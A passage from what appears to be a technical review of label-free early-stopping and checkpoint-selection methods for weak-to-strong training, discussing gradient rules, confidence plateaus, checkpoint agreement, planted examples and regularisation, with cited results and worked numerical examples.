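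Other gradient measures did much worse. In another MNIST test with half the labels randomised, training to the end gave a test error of 25.7% and cross-validation gave 17.9%. Stopping on the cosine similarity between gradients, which compares only their directions, gave 35.7%. A measure related to generalisation can therefore be worse than no stopping rule.

Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, instead asked whether the gradient is larger than chance alone would produce. Even when the student cannot improve on the full population of examples, the gradient on a finite training set will not be exactly zero. Their rule halts training when

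1 − (M/D) × Σ (g² / v) > 0

where M is the number of training examples and D the number of parameters. The sum runs over the parameters, with g the average gradient for each and v its variance between examples. For a single parameter with g = 0.02 and v = 1, the left side is 0.6 when M is 1,000, so training halts. When M is 10,000 it is −3, so training continues, because a larger training set makes the same small gradient more reliable.

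Mahsereci and colleagues assumed that the gradients are roughly normally distributed, treated the parameters as independent, and gave them all equal weight, as if they converged at similar speeds. When that was unrealistic, they suggested doing the calculation separately for groups of parameters, such as the layers of a network. Estimating the variance adds about 25% to the computation for each gradient. They tested the rule on linear and logistic regression and on small neural networks. *GradES* (2025) also looks for convergence, but mainly to make training faster. It stops updating individual weight matrices in a language model as their gradients become small.

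Neither gradient-based stopping rule can distinguish correct labels from a supervisor's systematic mistakes. If the supervisor favours long answers, every batch teaches the student to favour them, so gradient disparity can stay low while the student learns the habit. In Mahsereci and colleagues' rule, the full population consists of inputs with the supervisor's labels, so a student that copies its supervisor has the lowest loss on it. More weak labels make the supervisor's habits easier to detect, so the rule will tend to let the student keep learning them.

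A researcher can also test directly for memorisation by adding some inputs with random labels. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), Garg and colleagues proved that a model has generalised if it fits the correctly labelled training data but not randomly labelled examples mixed in with them. With 500 coin-flip labels on yes-or-no questions, a student that has memorised none of them should match 250, give or take 11. If it matches 300, it has started to memorise. But when the rest of the training set has weak labels, passing this test shows only that the student can predict the supervisor's labels on new inputs, possibly including the wrong ones.

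### Adapting the rules to short runs

These rules come from experiments with many passes over the same data, such as the 120 epochs Song and colleagues used. Weak-to-strong runs usually last one to three epochs. A one-epoch run gives no epoch-to-epoch counts of changed answers, and a three-epoch run gives only two. Finding a minimum with a higher count on either side takes at least three counts.

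The supervisor-accuracy rule can use the student's agreement with the supervisor's labels on each batch, measured just before the student trains on it. During the first epoch these examples are new to the student, so memorising cannot raise its agreement. The measurement adds almost no compute, because training already produces the predictions. A single batch of 32 examples is far too noisy, since the standard error is about 7 percentage points when agreement is near 0.80. Averaging over the last 50 batches (1,600 examples) reduces it to 1 point, but the average lags slightly behind the student's current agreement.

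Scoring before the update also means that agreement is measured on new examples. If the supervisor's mistakes are random, this agreement can reach the supervisor's accuracy only if the student answers everything correctly. A student that stayed at 90% accuracy would agree with an 80% accurate supervisor about 74% of the time, so the rule would never stop the run.

If the strong model agrees with the supervisor's labels more often than the supervisor is right on new examples, it may be copying the supervisor's mistakes. But the best checkpoint may not have passed yet, because both models may be getting the same questions wrong only because those questions are hard.

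Label Wave needs more frequent checkpoints. Yuan and colleagues wrote their algorithm in terms of training steps, so it can compare the student's answers every few hundred updates instead of every epoch. The intervals should contain the same number of updates, and the student should answer the same inputs at each checkpoint.

The number of inputs matters because few answers change over a short interval. If 3% change, a sample of 1,000 gives a count of about 30 with a standard error of 5, so a rise to 36 could easily be chance. With 10,000 inputs, a rise from 300 to 360 would be clear. But answering an input takes roughly a third as much compute as training on it, so running 20 checkpoints on 10,000 inputs would take more than three times as much compute as one epoch on 20,000 examples. Using 2,000 inputs would reduce this to two thirds of an epoch, but small changes in the count would again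 be hard to detect.

The learning rate can also create or hide a minimum in the count. Yuan and colleagues kept it fixed in their basic experiment, but people fine-tuning language models often raise it gradually at the start and then lower it towards zero. Few answers change during the first small updates, so the count may rise soon afterwards and leave a false first minimum at the beginning. Starting the count after the learning rate has finished rising avoids this. Near the end, the count may fall only because the updates are getting smaller, which can be avoided by keeping the learning rate constant after the initial increase.

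Gradient disparity needs fewer changes, because a researcher can compute it on five batches at every checkpoint. But five increases between closely spaced checkpoints are weaker evidence than five increases between epochs, so the threshold would have to be chosen again for short runs.

### What is known about language models

A limited literature search found no test of these stopping rules in weak-to-strong training or on fine-tuned language models. The only text experiment in Yuan and colleagues used a three-layer network on top of pretrained word representations. The rules depend on the model learning correct labels before incorrect ones, and there is some evidence on whether fine-tuned language models do this.

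*Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on noisy labels. After BERT learned the general pattern, the wrong labels had little effect on it for a long period before it began to memorise them. A pretrained image network started memorising immediately. When this period is long, the exact stopping point matters less, because any checkpoint within it should do about equally well.

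*Reason to Rote* (2025) found a similar order of learning in arithmetic. The training data included sums with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. Until about step 5,000, the models tended to answer these sums correctly, and then they began to memorise the wrong answers. This step resembles the point in Oh and colleagues' theorem. Stopping there would have helped little, though, because the models still answered new sums almost perfectly after memorising the errors.

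Evidence on real label errors is less favourable. *NoiseBench* (2024) compared simulated label errors with real ones in named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text). The real errors came from crowd workers, automatic labelling methods and a large language model. Models memorised the simulated errors only after a delay, but they began memorising the real ones immediately. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to weak-to-strong training, because some of its labels came from a model.

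The kind of error is a more likely cause of the overfitting than pre-training, since real mistakes often follow patterns that a model can learn. When *NoiseBench* repeated part of the experiment with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the model overfitted to crowd workers' errors even when it started from random weights instead of pre-trained ones.

The fine-tuning method may also affect when to stop. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites experiments by Kim and colleagues in which LoRA and similar methods were generally more robust to wrong labels than full fine-tuning, at error rates of 20% to 60%. Kim and colleagues attributed this to these methods changing the model in only a small number of directions, which limits how much it can memorise. That limit may delay memorisation of isolated errors, but the model needs little capacity to learn a simple habit such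 as favouring long answers.

If a supervisor's mistakes behave like the real errors in *NoiseBench*, the student will fit correct and wrong labels together from the start. Label Wave may then have no useful minimum, and the student will already have learned many wrong labels by the time its agreement with the supervisor's labels reaches the supervisor's accuracy.

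## Stopping on confidence and stability over unlabelled inputs

A researcher can also watch how the student behaves on a probe set, a fixed set of unlabelled inputs kept out of training. The student usually becomes more confident and changes fewer of its answers as training goes on, so the researcher can stop when its confidence and the rate of changed answers level off. These rules require no labels. But a student can become confident and stable either by learning to answer correctly or by learning its supervisor's errors, and its answers alone do not show which.

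### Measuring confidence and stability

Let the probe set contain n inputs, and let p(k) be the probability that checkpoint t gives to answer k on one of them. Four measurements are common:

- mean confidence: C(t) = (1/n) × Σ (largest p(k) for each input)
- mean entropy: H(t) = −(1/n) × Σ Σ p(k) log p(k), summed over inputs and answers
- rate of change over the last w checkpoints: r(t) = (C(t) − C(t − w)) / w, and likewise for H
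- checkpoint agreement: G(t) = the share of inputs on which checkpoint t gives the answer that most checkpoints give

Entropy measures how uncertain the student is. On a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0.69 if the student gives both answers equal probability, 0.50 if it gives one answer a probability of 0.8, and 0.06 if it gives one answer a probability of 0.99.

The entropy has to be calculated for each input before averaging. A student that is certain about every input but answers "yes" half the time has an average prediction that looks completely undecided. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained small networks on MNIST with various shares of wrong labels. The entropy of the average prediction stayed above 99% of its maximum throughout every run, so it would have been useless for deciding when to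 stop.

### A plateau rule

"Stop when confidence levels off" becomes a definite rule once someone fixes a window and a threshold:

1. Save checkpoints at equal intervals and compute C(t) on the same probe set each time, starting after the learning rate has finished rising.
2. Look at the latest four checkpoints (the window).
3. Halt when the highest and lowest values of C in the window differ by less than 0.01 (the threshold).
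4. Keep the earliest checkpoint in the window, since accuracy may already be falling by the end of it.

Suppose confidence C is 0.61, 0.68, 0.74, 0.78, 0.800, 0.804, 0.806 and 0.808 at the first eight checkpoints. The last four values differ by at most 0.008, so the rule stops training at checkpoint 8 and keeps checkpoint 5. With a threshold of 0.005, training would have continued. If C then rose to 0.95 and levelled off again at checkpoint 13, the rule would keep checkpoint 13 instead. The choice of checkpoint therefore depends on the threshold, and there is no obvious way to set the threshold without true labels.

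Sampling noise sets a lower limit on the threshold. If the change in confidence between two checkpoints varies across inputs with a standard deviation of 0.05, a probe set of 2,000 inputs measures the average change to within about 0.001.

Similar rules have long been used in active learning, where a model is trained repeatedly while people label more examples for it. *The Use of Unlabeled Data versus Labeled Data for Stopping Active Learning* (2019) describes several that use unlabelled text. Laws and Schütze stop when the gradient of the model's confidence drops below a threshold, and Vlachos stops when confidence falls for three models in a row. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker compare the predictions of successive models on a fixed "stop set" and stop when they stabilise. These rules are meant for deciding when to stop collecting labels that are assumed to be good, so a model that has settled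 has probably settled on something useful. That inference is not safe when the labels come from a weak supervisor.

### Confidence also rises while the student learns errors

In one case, a plateau in confidence would mark the right point to stop. Suppose the supervisor flips 20% of its hard labels at random. A student that knows every correct answer but can't predict the flips minimises its loss by giving each correct answer a probability of 0.8. Its confidence should level off there and rise further only as it begins to memorise individual labels. The early flat stretch in the example above has this shape.

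Mistakes that the student can predict remove the flat stretch. Training on hard labels rewards a student for being as confident as it is likely to match the supervisor. If its confidence is well calibrated in this sense, then on new inputs

mean confidence = agreement with the supervisor

In the invented run used earlier for held-out weak labels, a calibrated student's mean confidence would therefore rise with agreement, from 0.826 to 0.908, while its true accuracy fell. The confidence rule uses no weak labels, but it has the same bias as the rule based on held-out weak labels, because the student learned its confidence from weak labels.

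Baygorrea and Gomes's experiments show how long confidence can keep rising after accuracy peaks, even when the label errors are random. They replaced a share of the MNIST labels with random wrong digits and trained for 200 epochs, with ten runs at each error rate.

| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when half the wrong labels were memorised | Final test accuracy |
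|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 18.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 20.1 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 20.9 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 23.2 | 20.0% |

Mean entropy on the training set fell throughout training at every error rate, both while the networks were improving and while they were getting worse. With 60% of the labels wrong, mean confidence was still only about 0.58 at epoch 20, when the networks had memorised nearly half of the wrong labels, so a researcher waiting for high confidence would have stopped far too late.

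Baygorrea and Gomes tested a plateau in the training loss, not in confidence. Their rule stopped training at the first epoch where the loss had fallen by less than 1% over the preceding five. Both this rule and training to the end gave accuracy 12 to 66 percentage points below that of the best epoch. The loss kept falling because the networks were still memorising wrong labels, which would also delay a plateau in confidence.

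They also tried stopping at the peak of a measure called statistical complexity, instead of at a plateau. This measure multiplies the entropy of each prediction by its distance from a uniform distribution over the classes. It is zero when a prediction is completely undecided or completely certain, so its average rises and then falls as the student becomes more confident. With up to 40% of the labels wrong, stopping at the peak did about as well as established rules. At 60% and above, it lost much more accuracy because the peak came after memorisation had begun.

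The results were also worse for errors with a pattern. When every wrong label was the next digit up, the complexity peak came within the first two epochs and other stopping rules did better. With 40% of the labels wrong in this way, after one epoch the networks classified about 19% of the images as the next digit up, largely regardless of whether those images had wrong labels. They had started learning the pattern before they had memorised anything. A weak supervisor's consistent errors could affect a student in a similar way, although these networks were small and the errors artificial.

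Another drawback of confidence is that it depends on the scale of the student's raw scores. Dividing all the scores by the same constant changes every probability but none of the answers. When Baygorrea and Gomes did this, the timing of the complexity peak changed enough to fail the robustness test they had set in advance. A rule that stops training when confidence reaches a set level has the same problem.

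### Soft labels and the supervisor's own confidence

With soft labels, a plateau may mean only that the student has become as confident as its supervisor. Cross-entropy on soft labels, which Burns and colleagues used for their language tasks, is lowest when the student's probabilities match the supervisor's. If the supervisor assigns a label a probability of 0.6 and the student assigns it 0.9, the loss pushes the student's probability down towards 0.6, even if the label is correct.

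The student often cannot reproduce every difference in the supervisor's labels, and its best prediction for inputs it cannot distinguish is the average of their labels. If the supervisor gives two such inputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for "yes", the student's best prediction is 0.6 for both, so its mean confidence is 0.6. The supervisor's mean confidence is 0.8, the average of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.7 for "no". In general, a student that fits soft labels as well as it can will be, on average, no more confident than its supervisor.

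This limit does not have to hold for earlier checkpoints. A strong pretrained model may start with a confidence of 0.9 and drift down to a supervisor's 0.75, so the curve can level off from above. Whether confidence rises or falls to the supervisor's level, a plateau there is a sign of thorough imitation, and the best checkpoint may come well before it.

In tri-training, models label new examples for one another. *Teacher-Student Learning Paradigm for Tri-training* (2019) stops training when the student's confidence threshold reaches its teachers'. The reasoning is that the student then has nothing left to learn from them. That makes sense if the aim is to absorb what the teachers know, but a weak supervisor's student should stop before it has absorbed all of it.

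Confidence is an even weaker guide to accuracy when the training method rewards it directly. The confidence loss makes the student more confident in both right and wrong answers, so a rise or plateau in confidence reflects the loss more than it reflects accuracy.

### Choosing the checkpoint that agrees with the others

Checkpoint agreement finds the most common answer to each question across a run's checkpoints, then selects the checkpoint whose answers match these most often. It doesn't use probabilities. The reasoning is that mistakes which come and go during training won't be the most common answer.

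In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), Chang, Zhang and Wu tested this rule against two that need correct answers. One chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on labelled validation questions, and the other the checkpoint that assigned the highest likelihood to the reference answers. All three rules chose among checkpoints from finished runs.

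Chang and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Most runs used LoRA, and training lasted about three passes over some 2,700 examples, or nine in the longest runs. They saved a checkpoint every 25 updates, which gave them 10, 11 or 31 to choose from. The main analysis covered 60 runs on mathematics, tested on 1,319 grade-school problems from GSM8K or 500 harder ones from MATH-500. They also trained 12 new models on commonsense questions and tested them on 4,000 questions from eight tasks. For 12 of the GSM8K runs, they repeated the selection with a larger validation set.

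The table shows how many percentage points each rule gained over simply keeping the last checkpoint, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Rule | Mathematics (305 to 313 validation examples) | Commonsense (1,024) | GSM8K, larger validation set (1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled accuracy | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) | +0.35 (−0.36 to +1.34) |
| Labelled likelihood | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) | −0.10 (−0.97 to +1.36) |
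| Checkpoint agreement | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) | +0.03 (−0.28 to +0.39) |

Agreement, which uses only the questions, did as well as labelled accuracy in the first two comparisons. It beat likelihood by 0.85 points on mathematics and 1.08 on commonsense. But none of the rules clearly beat the last checkpoint. Agreement did slightly better with the full set of questions than with 32, by 0.29 points on mathematics and 0.27 on commonsense.

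Choosing an earlier checkpoint over the last one may have offered very little gain. Chang and colleagues split the test questions in half and picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other, so most of the apparent regret from keeping the last checkpoint was due to chance. Checkpoint agreement showed the same bias to a smaller degree, gaining 0.28 points on the questions used for the vote and losing 0.03 on the others. The probe set should therefore be separate from the test set, even though it has no labels.

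The students were trained on answers from MetaMathQA and Commonsense170K, two existing question-and-answer datasets, rather than on a weak supervisor's labels. They therefore had no weaker model to imitate, and their last checkpoints were about as good as any. The results show that agreement is a reasonable substitute for labelled accuracy in ordinary fine-tuning, but not that it can find an early peak caused by imitation.

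### How the majority can favour late checkpoints

There is good reason to doubt that a majority vote across checkpoints can identify when to stop. If most checkpoints come after the peak in accuracy, most of the votes come from overtrained checkpoints, and the mistakes the student has copied from the weak supervisor become the majority answer.

In an invented run with 100 yes-or-no questions, the student gets 66 right and 16 wrong at every checkpoint. It gets another 8 wrong at checkpoint 1 and right from checkpoint 2 onward. It gets the remaining 10 right at first, but switches to its supervisor's wrong answers on 6 of them at checkpoint 3 and on the other 4 at checkpoint 4. The table shows how often the student agrees with the majority answer across its saved checkpoints if the researcher saves three, five or seven of them.

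| Checkpoint | Correct answers | Agreement, 3 saved | Agreement, 5 saved | Agreement, 7 saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 92 | 86 | 82 |
| 2 | 84 | **100** | 94 | 90 |
| 3 | 78 | 94 | **100** | 96 |
| 4 | 74 | | 96 | **100** |
| 5 | 74 | | 96 | **100** |
| 6 and 7 | 74 | | | **100** |

With three checkpoints, the rule picks the best one. With five, it picks checkpoint 3, which gives 6 fewer correct answers than the best one, and with seven it picks one of the last four, which gives 10 fewer. The early checkpoints are identical in all three cases, and training for longer changed only the majority.

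Saving more checkpoints early in the run would shift the majority back, but the choice would then depend on the saving schedule, and setting that schedule correctly requires already knowing roughly where the peak is. A sensible check is to repeat the vote without the last third of the checkpoints. If the choice moves earlier, agreement probably depends on the length of the run.

Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it avoids this problem. This method applies Label Wave's count of changed answers to unlabelled inputs, and it has the same difficulty with mistakes the student learns smoothly.

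### Tests in weak-to-strong training

A search of research preprints, but not blogs or forums, found no experiment that uses the student's confidence or entropy to decide when to stop weak-to-strong training and measures the regret. Related work uses confidence and entropy for other purposes.

*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that most earlier attempts to identify correct weak labels used measures such as entropy or agreement between models. This helps choose training data but doesn't determine when to stop training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) concludes that lower entropy in the student's predictions strengthens weak-to-strong generalisation. This supports designing the training loss to favour low entropy, but it doesn't show that the checkpoint with the lowest entropy is the best in its run, since a student that confidently copies its supervisor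 also has low entropy.

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores each checkpoint on the recent training samples that the model was least sure about, for example the most uncertain 3%. The method uses uncertainty to choose the test cases, but it still needs a reliable way to score the answers. If a weak supervisor's verdicts were used as the score, the method would favour checkpoints that imitate the supervisor on the hardest questions.

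The most successful label-free rule of this type comes from outlier detection. In *EntropyStop*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on data containing some unusual examples. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. Its loss is the reconstruction error, so training needs no labels, and a large error marks an input as a likely outlier. If training runs too long, the network learns to reconstruct the outliers too.

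Their rule uses the entropy of the losses, which is different from the entropy of a prediction. Let u be each input's share of the total loss on a fixed sample. Then

loss entropy = −Σ u log u

Five inputs with equal losses have a loss entropy of 1.61. If one input has a loss of 6 and the other four have a loss of 1, the entropy is 1.23. Low loss entropy therefore means that a few inputs account for most of the total loss. Huang and colleagues stop training near the minimum. In one run of 300 iterations, the minimum came at iteration 49, the iteration at which detection was best. Over 47 datasets, autoencoders with this rule did better than ensembles of autoencoders and took less than 2% of the training time.

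The method works because outliers are rare and scattered, so the network learns the normal examples first. Huang and colleagues treat this as a basic assumption. Random label errors resemble such outliers, but a supervisor's systematic mistakes are neither rare nor scattered. A student also has no classification loss on unlabelled inputs.

### Planted examples

Confidence and stability are connected to the truth only through the student. Planted examples add a direct connection. These are artificial inputs whose correct answers are known because of how someone made them, such as a working program with a bug inserted, or a large number made by multiplying two primes, where the task is to find the factors. The answers are true labels, so a stopping rule that uses them is not strictly label-free, but people can make planted examples without being able to solve the real problems.

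Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, stopped training in this way. Their classifier looks for exploding stars and other short-lived objects by comparing new telescope images with older ones. Most of the apparent changes are false alarms caused by noise or poor image alignment. They added artificial supernova-like points of light to the images and labelled these "transient". They labelled every detection from the real survey "bogus", knowing that some were genuine. Since validation accuracy would have rewarded the classifier for repeating those wrong labels, they chose the checkpoint using the miss rate on the planted objects:

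miss rate = planted objects classified as bogus / all planted objects

A low miss rate is not enough, because a classifier that labels everything a transient misses nothing. A classifier that learns to separate planted objects from survey detections, which is the task the training labels define, also misses no planted objects, but it would find no real transients. Planting false alarms as well as transients would expose the first failure, but Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues note that false alarms are varied and hard to simulate. Their results compare training methods, not stopping rules, so they do not show how close this rule came to the best checkpoint.

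Planted cases can also be easier than real ones. The detection software found only 51,550 of the 89,570 planted objects, and most of those it missed were faint, so many of the hardest cases never reached the classifier. The planted objects imitated only supernovae, but they seem to have represented some neighbouring types as well. With the original training data, a classifier trained in the ordinary way recognised 88.5% of supernova-like detections and 91.4% of other transients in a hand-checked set.

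In weak-to-strong training, the researcher can also run the supervisor on the planted examples and measure the student's accuracy separately on those the supervisor gets right (a) and those it gets wrong (b). A fall in b is direct evidence that the student is giving up correct answers to imitate the supervisor. With 200 planted questions that the supervisor gets wrong, the standard error of b is at most about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 55% to 30%.

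If the planted questions are too easy for the supervisor, the checkpoint with the highest overall score on them can still be the wrong one. In the same invented run, a rises from 0.92 to 0.96 while b falls from 0.55 to 0.30.

| Supervisor's accuracy | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as on the real questions | 0.846 | 0.828 |
| 95%, on easy planted questions | 0.902 | 0.927 |

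The later checkpoint scores higher on the easy questions even though every answer is known to be correct. In this run, the supervisor must be wrong on at least 14% of the planted questions for the better checkpoint to score higher. Weighting a and b by the supervisor's estimated accuracy on real questions corrects for this if the student behaves the same on planted and real questions of each kind.

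That condition fails if the supervisor makes different mistakes on the two sets. An inserted bug is usually a small local fault, and a supervisor that misses such faults may also tend to approve badly designed programs. A student could learn this tendency without getting worse at finding inserted bugs. Inserted bugs may also have a recognisable style that lets the student find them without understanding the code.

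A partial check is to track the student's agreement with the supervisor on both the real inputs and the planted examples, which requires no true labels for the real inputs. If agreement keeps rising on the real inputs but stays flat on the planted examples, the student is learning something from the weak labels that the planted examples do not test. The planted examples should then no longer be used to decide when to stop.

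## Training so that the stopping point matters less

Label-free stopping rules are least reliable when the supervisor's mistakes are systematic. A researcher can also change the training method so that accuracy falls less after its peak. Suppose accuracy peaks at 0.81 and declines to 0.78 with ordinary training, but peaks at 0.80 and declines to 0.795 with a modified method. Someone with true labels would choose ordinary training and stop at its peak. Without true labels, the modified method may be the better choice, because stopping anywhere after its peak loses at most 0.005.

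### The auxiliary confidence loss

The best-known method of this kind is the auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which replaces part of each weak label with the student's own answer. On a yes-or-no question, let w be the weak label (the supervisor's probability for "yes") and f the student's current probability for "yes". Each batch then goes through four steps:

1. Set a threshold so that f is above it for exactly half of the batch.
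2. Turn the student's predictions into hard answers: h = 1 if f is above the threshold and h = 0 otherwise.
3. Mix the two: target = (1 − α) × w + α × h.
4. Update the student with cross-entropy against this target.

The weight α rises linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the supervisor leans towards "no" on a question (w = 0.3) and the student leans towards "yes" (f = 0.7). Because f is above the threshold of 0.55, h = 1. At full strength, the target for one of the largest students is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Cross-entropy changes the student's raw score for "yes" in proportion to the target minus f. The table shows how this difference changes during the warm-up if f stays at 0.7.

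| Share of training completed | α | Target | Push on the "yes" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 10% | 0.375 | 0.56 | −0.14 |
| 20% or more | 0.75 | 0.825 | +0.125 |

At the start, the student learns the task from the weak label w alone. Later, the loss reinforces its disagreement with the supervisor, which requires using the student's hard answer in the target. If the target used the student's own probability f instead, held fixed during the update, the push would be (1 − α) × (w − f), which is smaller than in ordinary training but in the same direction.

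The balanced threshold keeps the student from drifting towards a single answer. If the student's probabilities for "yes" on four questions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 would turn all four into "yes", and training would reinforce that. The balanced threshold turns only the top two into "yes". Splitting the answers evenly assumes that both are equally common. If only 30% of the correct answers are "yes", at least 20% of the hard answers must be wrong, so the researcher should estimate the right split from the weak labels instead. Balancing made little difference for most of the models and datasets that Burns and colleagues tried, but helped a lot in a few cases.

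### How much it reduces stopping regret

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced the advantage of true-label stopping over weak-label stopping, from 15 points of PGR to about 5 for large gaps between supervisor and student. Part of that reduction comes from the higher scores, since a student that recovers 80% of the gap can hardly gain more than 20 points from better stopping. But the students also agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes, so the loss seems to work as intended.

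The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small, and it gave little protection against mistakes that were very easy to copy. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding a sentence with the supervisor's answer to every prompt. Compared with the original tasks, average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is probably because the student had learned to repeat the supervisor's answer before α was large, so its own hard answers contained the same mistakes.

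EleutherAI found weaker evidence for the confidence loss with its Qwen supervisor and Llama student. The loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. If the two were equally good, a result at least that lopsided in its favour would occur only about 1.3% of the time (p ≈ 0.013). But a test that also considers the size of the differences gave p = 0.135, and one based on their ranks gave p = 0.079. The differences were therefore probably fairly large on the few datasets where the confidence loss did worse. EleutherAI also points out that its two models are so close in size that little effect would be expected from OpenAI's results.

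### Holding the student to its earlier predictions

Early-learning regularisation, or ELR, comes from research on mislabelled images. Oh and colleagues suggested that the decline in their experiment came from mislabelled examples, which dominate the updates once the network has fitted the correct ones. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that this happens even in a linear classifier that separates two clusters of points with some random labels. Their method keeps a running average of the student's past predictions for each training example and rewards the student for staying close to it:

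loss = cross-entropy + λ × average of log(1 − Σ p(k) t(k))

Here p(k) is the student's probability for answer k, t(k) is the running average of that probability, and λ sets the strength of the extra term. After each prediction, t becomes βt + (1 − β)p, where β, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the average changes.

Suppose the weak label is a hard "no", the student currently gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, and its running average for "yes" is 0.8. Cross-entropy pushes the "yes" score down by 0.70. The sum in the formula is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the extra term pushes the score up by

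λ × 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.33λ

With λ = 3, the net push is about +0.29, so the student keeps its answer. With λ = 1, it is −0.37, so the student gradually adopts the weak supervisor's label. On a correctly labelled example, both terms push the same way, and the extra term keeps pushing after the push from cross-entropy has faded.

The table shows some of the test accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. Bootstrapping, like the confidence loss, mixes the given label with the network's own prediction.

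| Wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Bootstrapping | ELR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, random | 81.9% | 82.2% | 89.2% |
| 80%, random | 53.8% | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| 40%, following a pattern between classes | 80.1% | 81.2% | 90.1% |

The last row is encouraging, because a weak supervisor's mistakes also follow patterns. But in that experiment most images in each class still had the right label, so the network could learn from the correct labels first. A supervisor that always approves long answers would mislabel nearly every long wrong answer, and the student's early predictions might already share the mistake, which ELR would then preserve. Bootstrapping gave only a small gain on noisy images, yet a similar method worked very well for large language models, so image results are evidently a poor guide to which method will help in weak-to-strong training.

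ELR does not remove the need to choose a checkpoint either. Liu and colleagues reported two scores for an extended version, ELR+: the accuracy of a checkpoint chosen with a separate validation set, and the highest accuracy reached during training. The highest accuracy was 0.1 to 3.5 points above the accuracy of the chosen checkpoint in the ten settings tested. Part of the difference arises because taking a maximum biases the score upward, and setting aside the validation set may also have left less data for training.

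If training lasts a single epoch, the student sees each example only once, so there are no past predictions on that example to average into a target. ELR+ can avoid this problem because it takes its targets from a copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the student's. This copy can make predictions on examples that the student has not yet trained on.

### Filtering and relabelling

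The two-stage method of Shi and colleagues removes doubtful labels before the strong model trains on them. In the first stage, the supervisor writes ten worked solutions to each mathematics problem. The researchers measure the supervisor's consistency as the share of solutions that reach the most common answer. They discard problems where this share falls below a chosen threshold and fine-tune the strong model on the rest.

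Filtering removes hard problems along with wrong answers. On MATH, a collection of competition-style problems, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale as the threshold rose. The second stage therefore brings some of the discarded problems back. The fine-tuned student answers them several times, the researchers keep the problems on which it is consistent, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on both sets. In one GSM8K run, the second stage raised accuracy from 80.1% to 81.5% with this consistency filter and lowered it to 78.8% without it.

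The table shows PGR for the two pairs of models. A value above 100% means that the student beat the ceiling.

| | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weak-to-strong training | 7% | 36% | 51% | 66% |
| First stage, threshold 30% | 82% | 36% | 74% | 120% |
| First stage, threshold 50% | 75% | 66% | 78% | 76% |
| First stage, threshold 70% | 99% | 113% | 83% | 61% |
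| First stage, threshold 90% | 96% | 94% | 73% | 7% |
| Best result after the second stage | 121% | 121% | 90% | 127% |

On GSM8K, every threshold was far better than no filtering, but on MATH the choice of threshold was critical. A threshold of 70% was the best in three of the four columns but did worse than ordinary training for DeepSeek on MATH. There, PGR was 112 points lower with a threshold of 90% than with 30%, a difference many times the 5 to 15 points that Burns and colleagues gained from better stopping. The DeepSeek supervisor solved only 11.4% of the MATH test problems, so a high threshold probably left too few problems to train on, and mostly easy ones.

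The scores in the best rows are also somewhat inflated, because they are the highest of many on a small test set. When Shi and colleagues retested the DeepSeek models on about 5,000 MATH problems instead of 500, the 127% fell to 107%. The gains were smaller on classification. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student rose from 49.5% to 57.7% after the first stage and 60.8% after the second.

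Relabelling should limit the damage from late stopping. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its student 78%, a second student that perfectly copied the first student's labels would be right 78% of the time instead of 70%. EleutherAI made this argument for a simpler scheme, in which the student relabels all the training data, and tried two rounds of it. Performance did not consistently improve on the first student's. EleutherAI also tried dropping the 10% of examples where the weak labels disagreed most with a simple classifier built on the strong model's internal activations, but this did not help either.

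Burns and colleagues had little success with filtering either. They kept only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class with the highest supervisor confidence. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

### Regularisation that did not help

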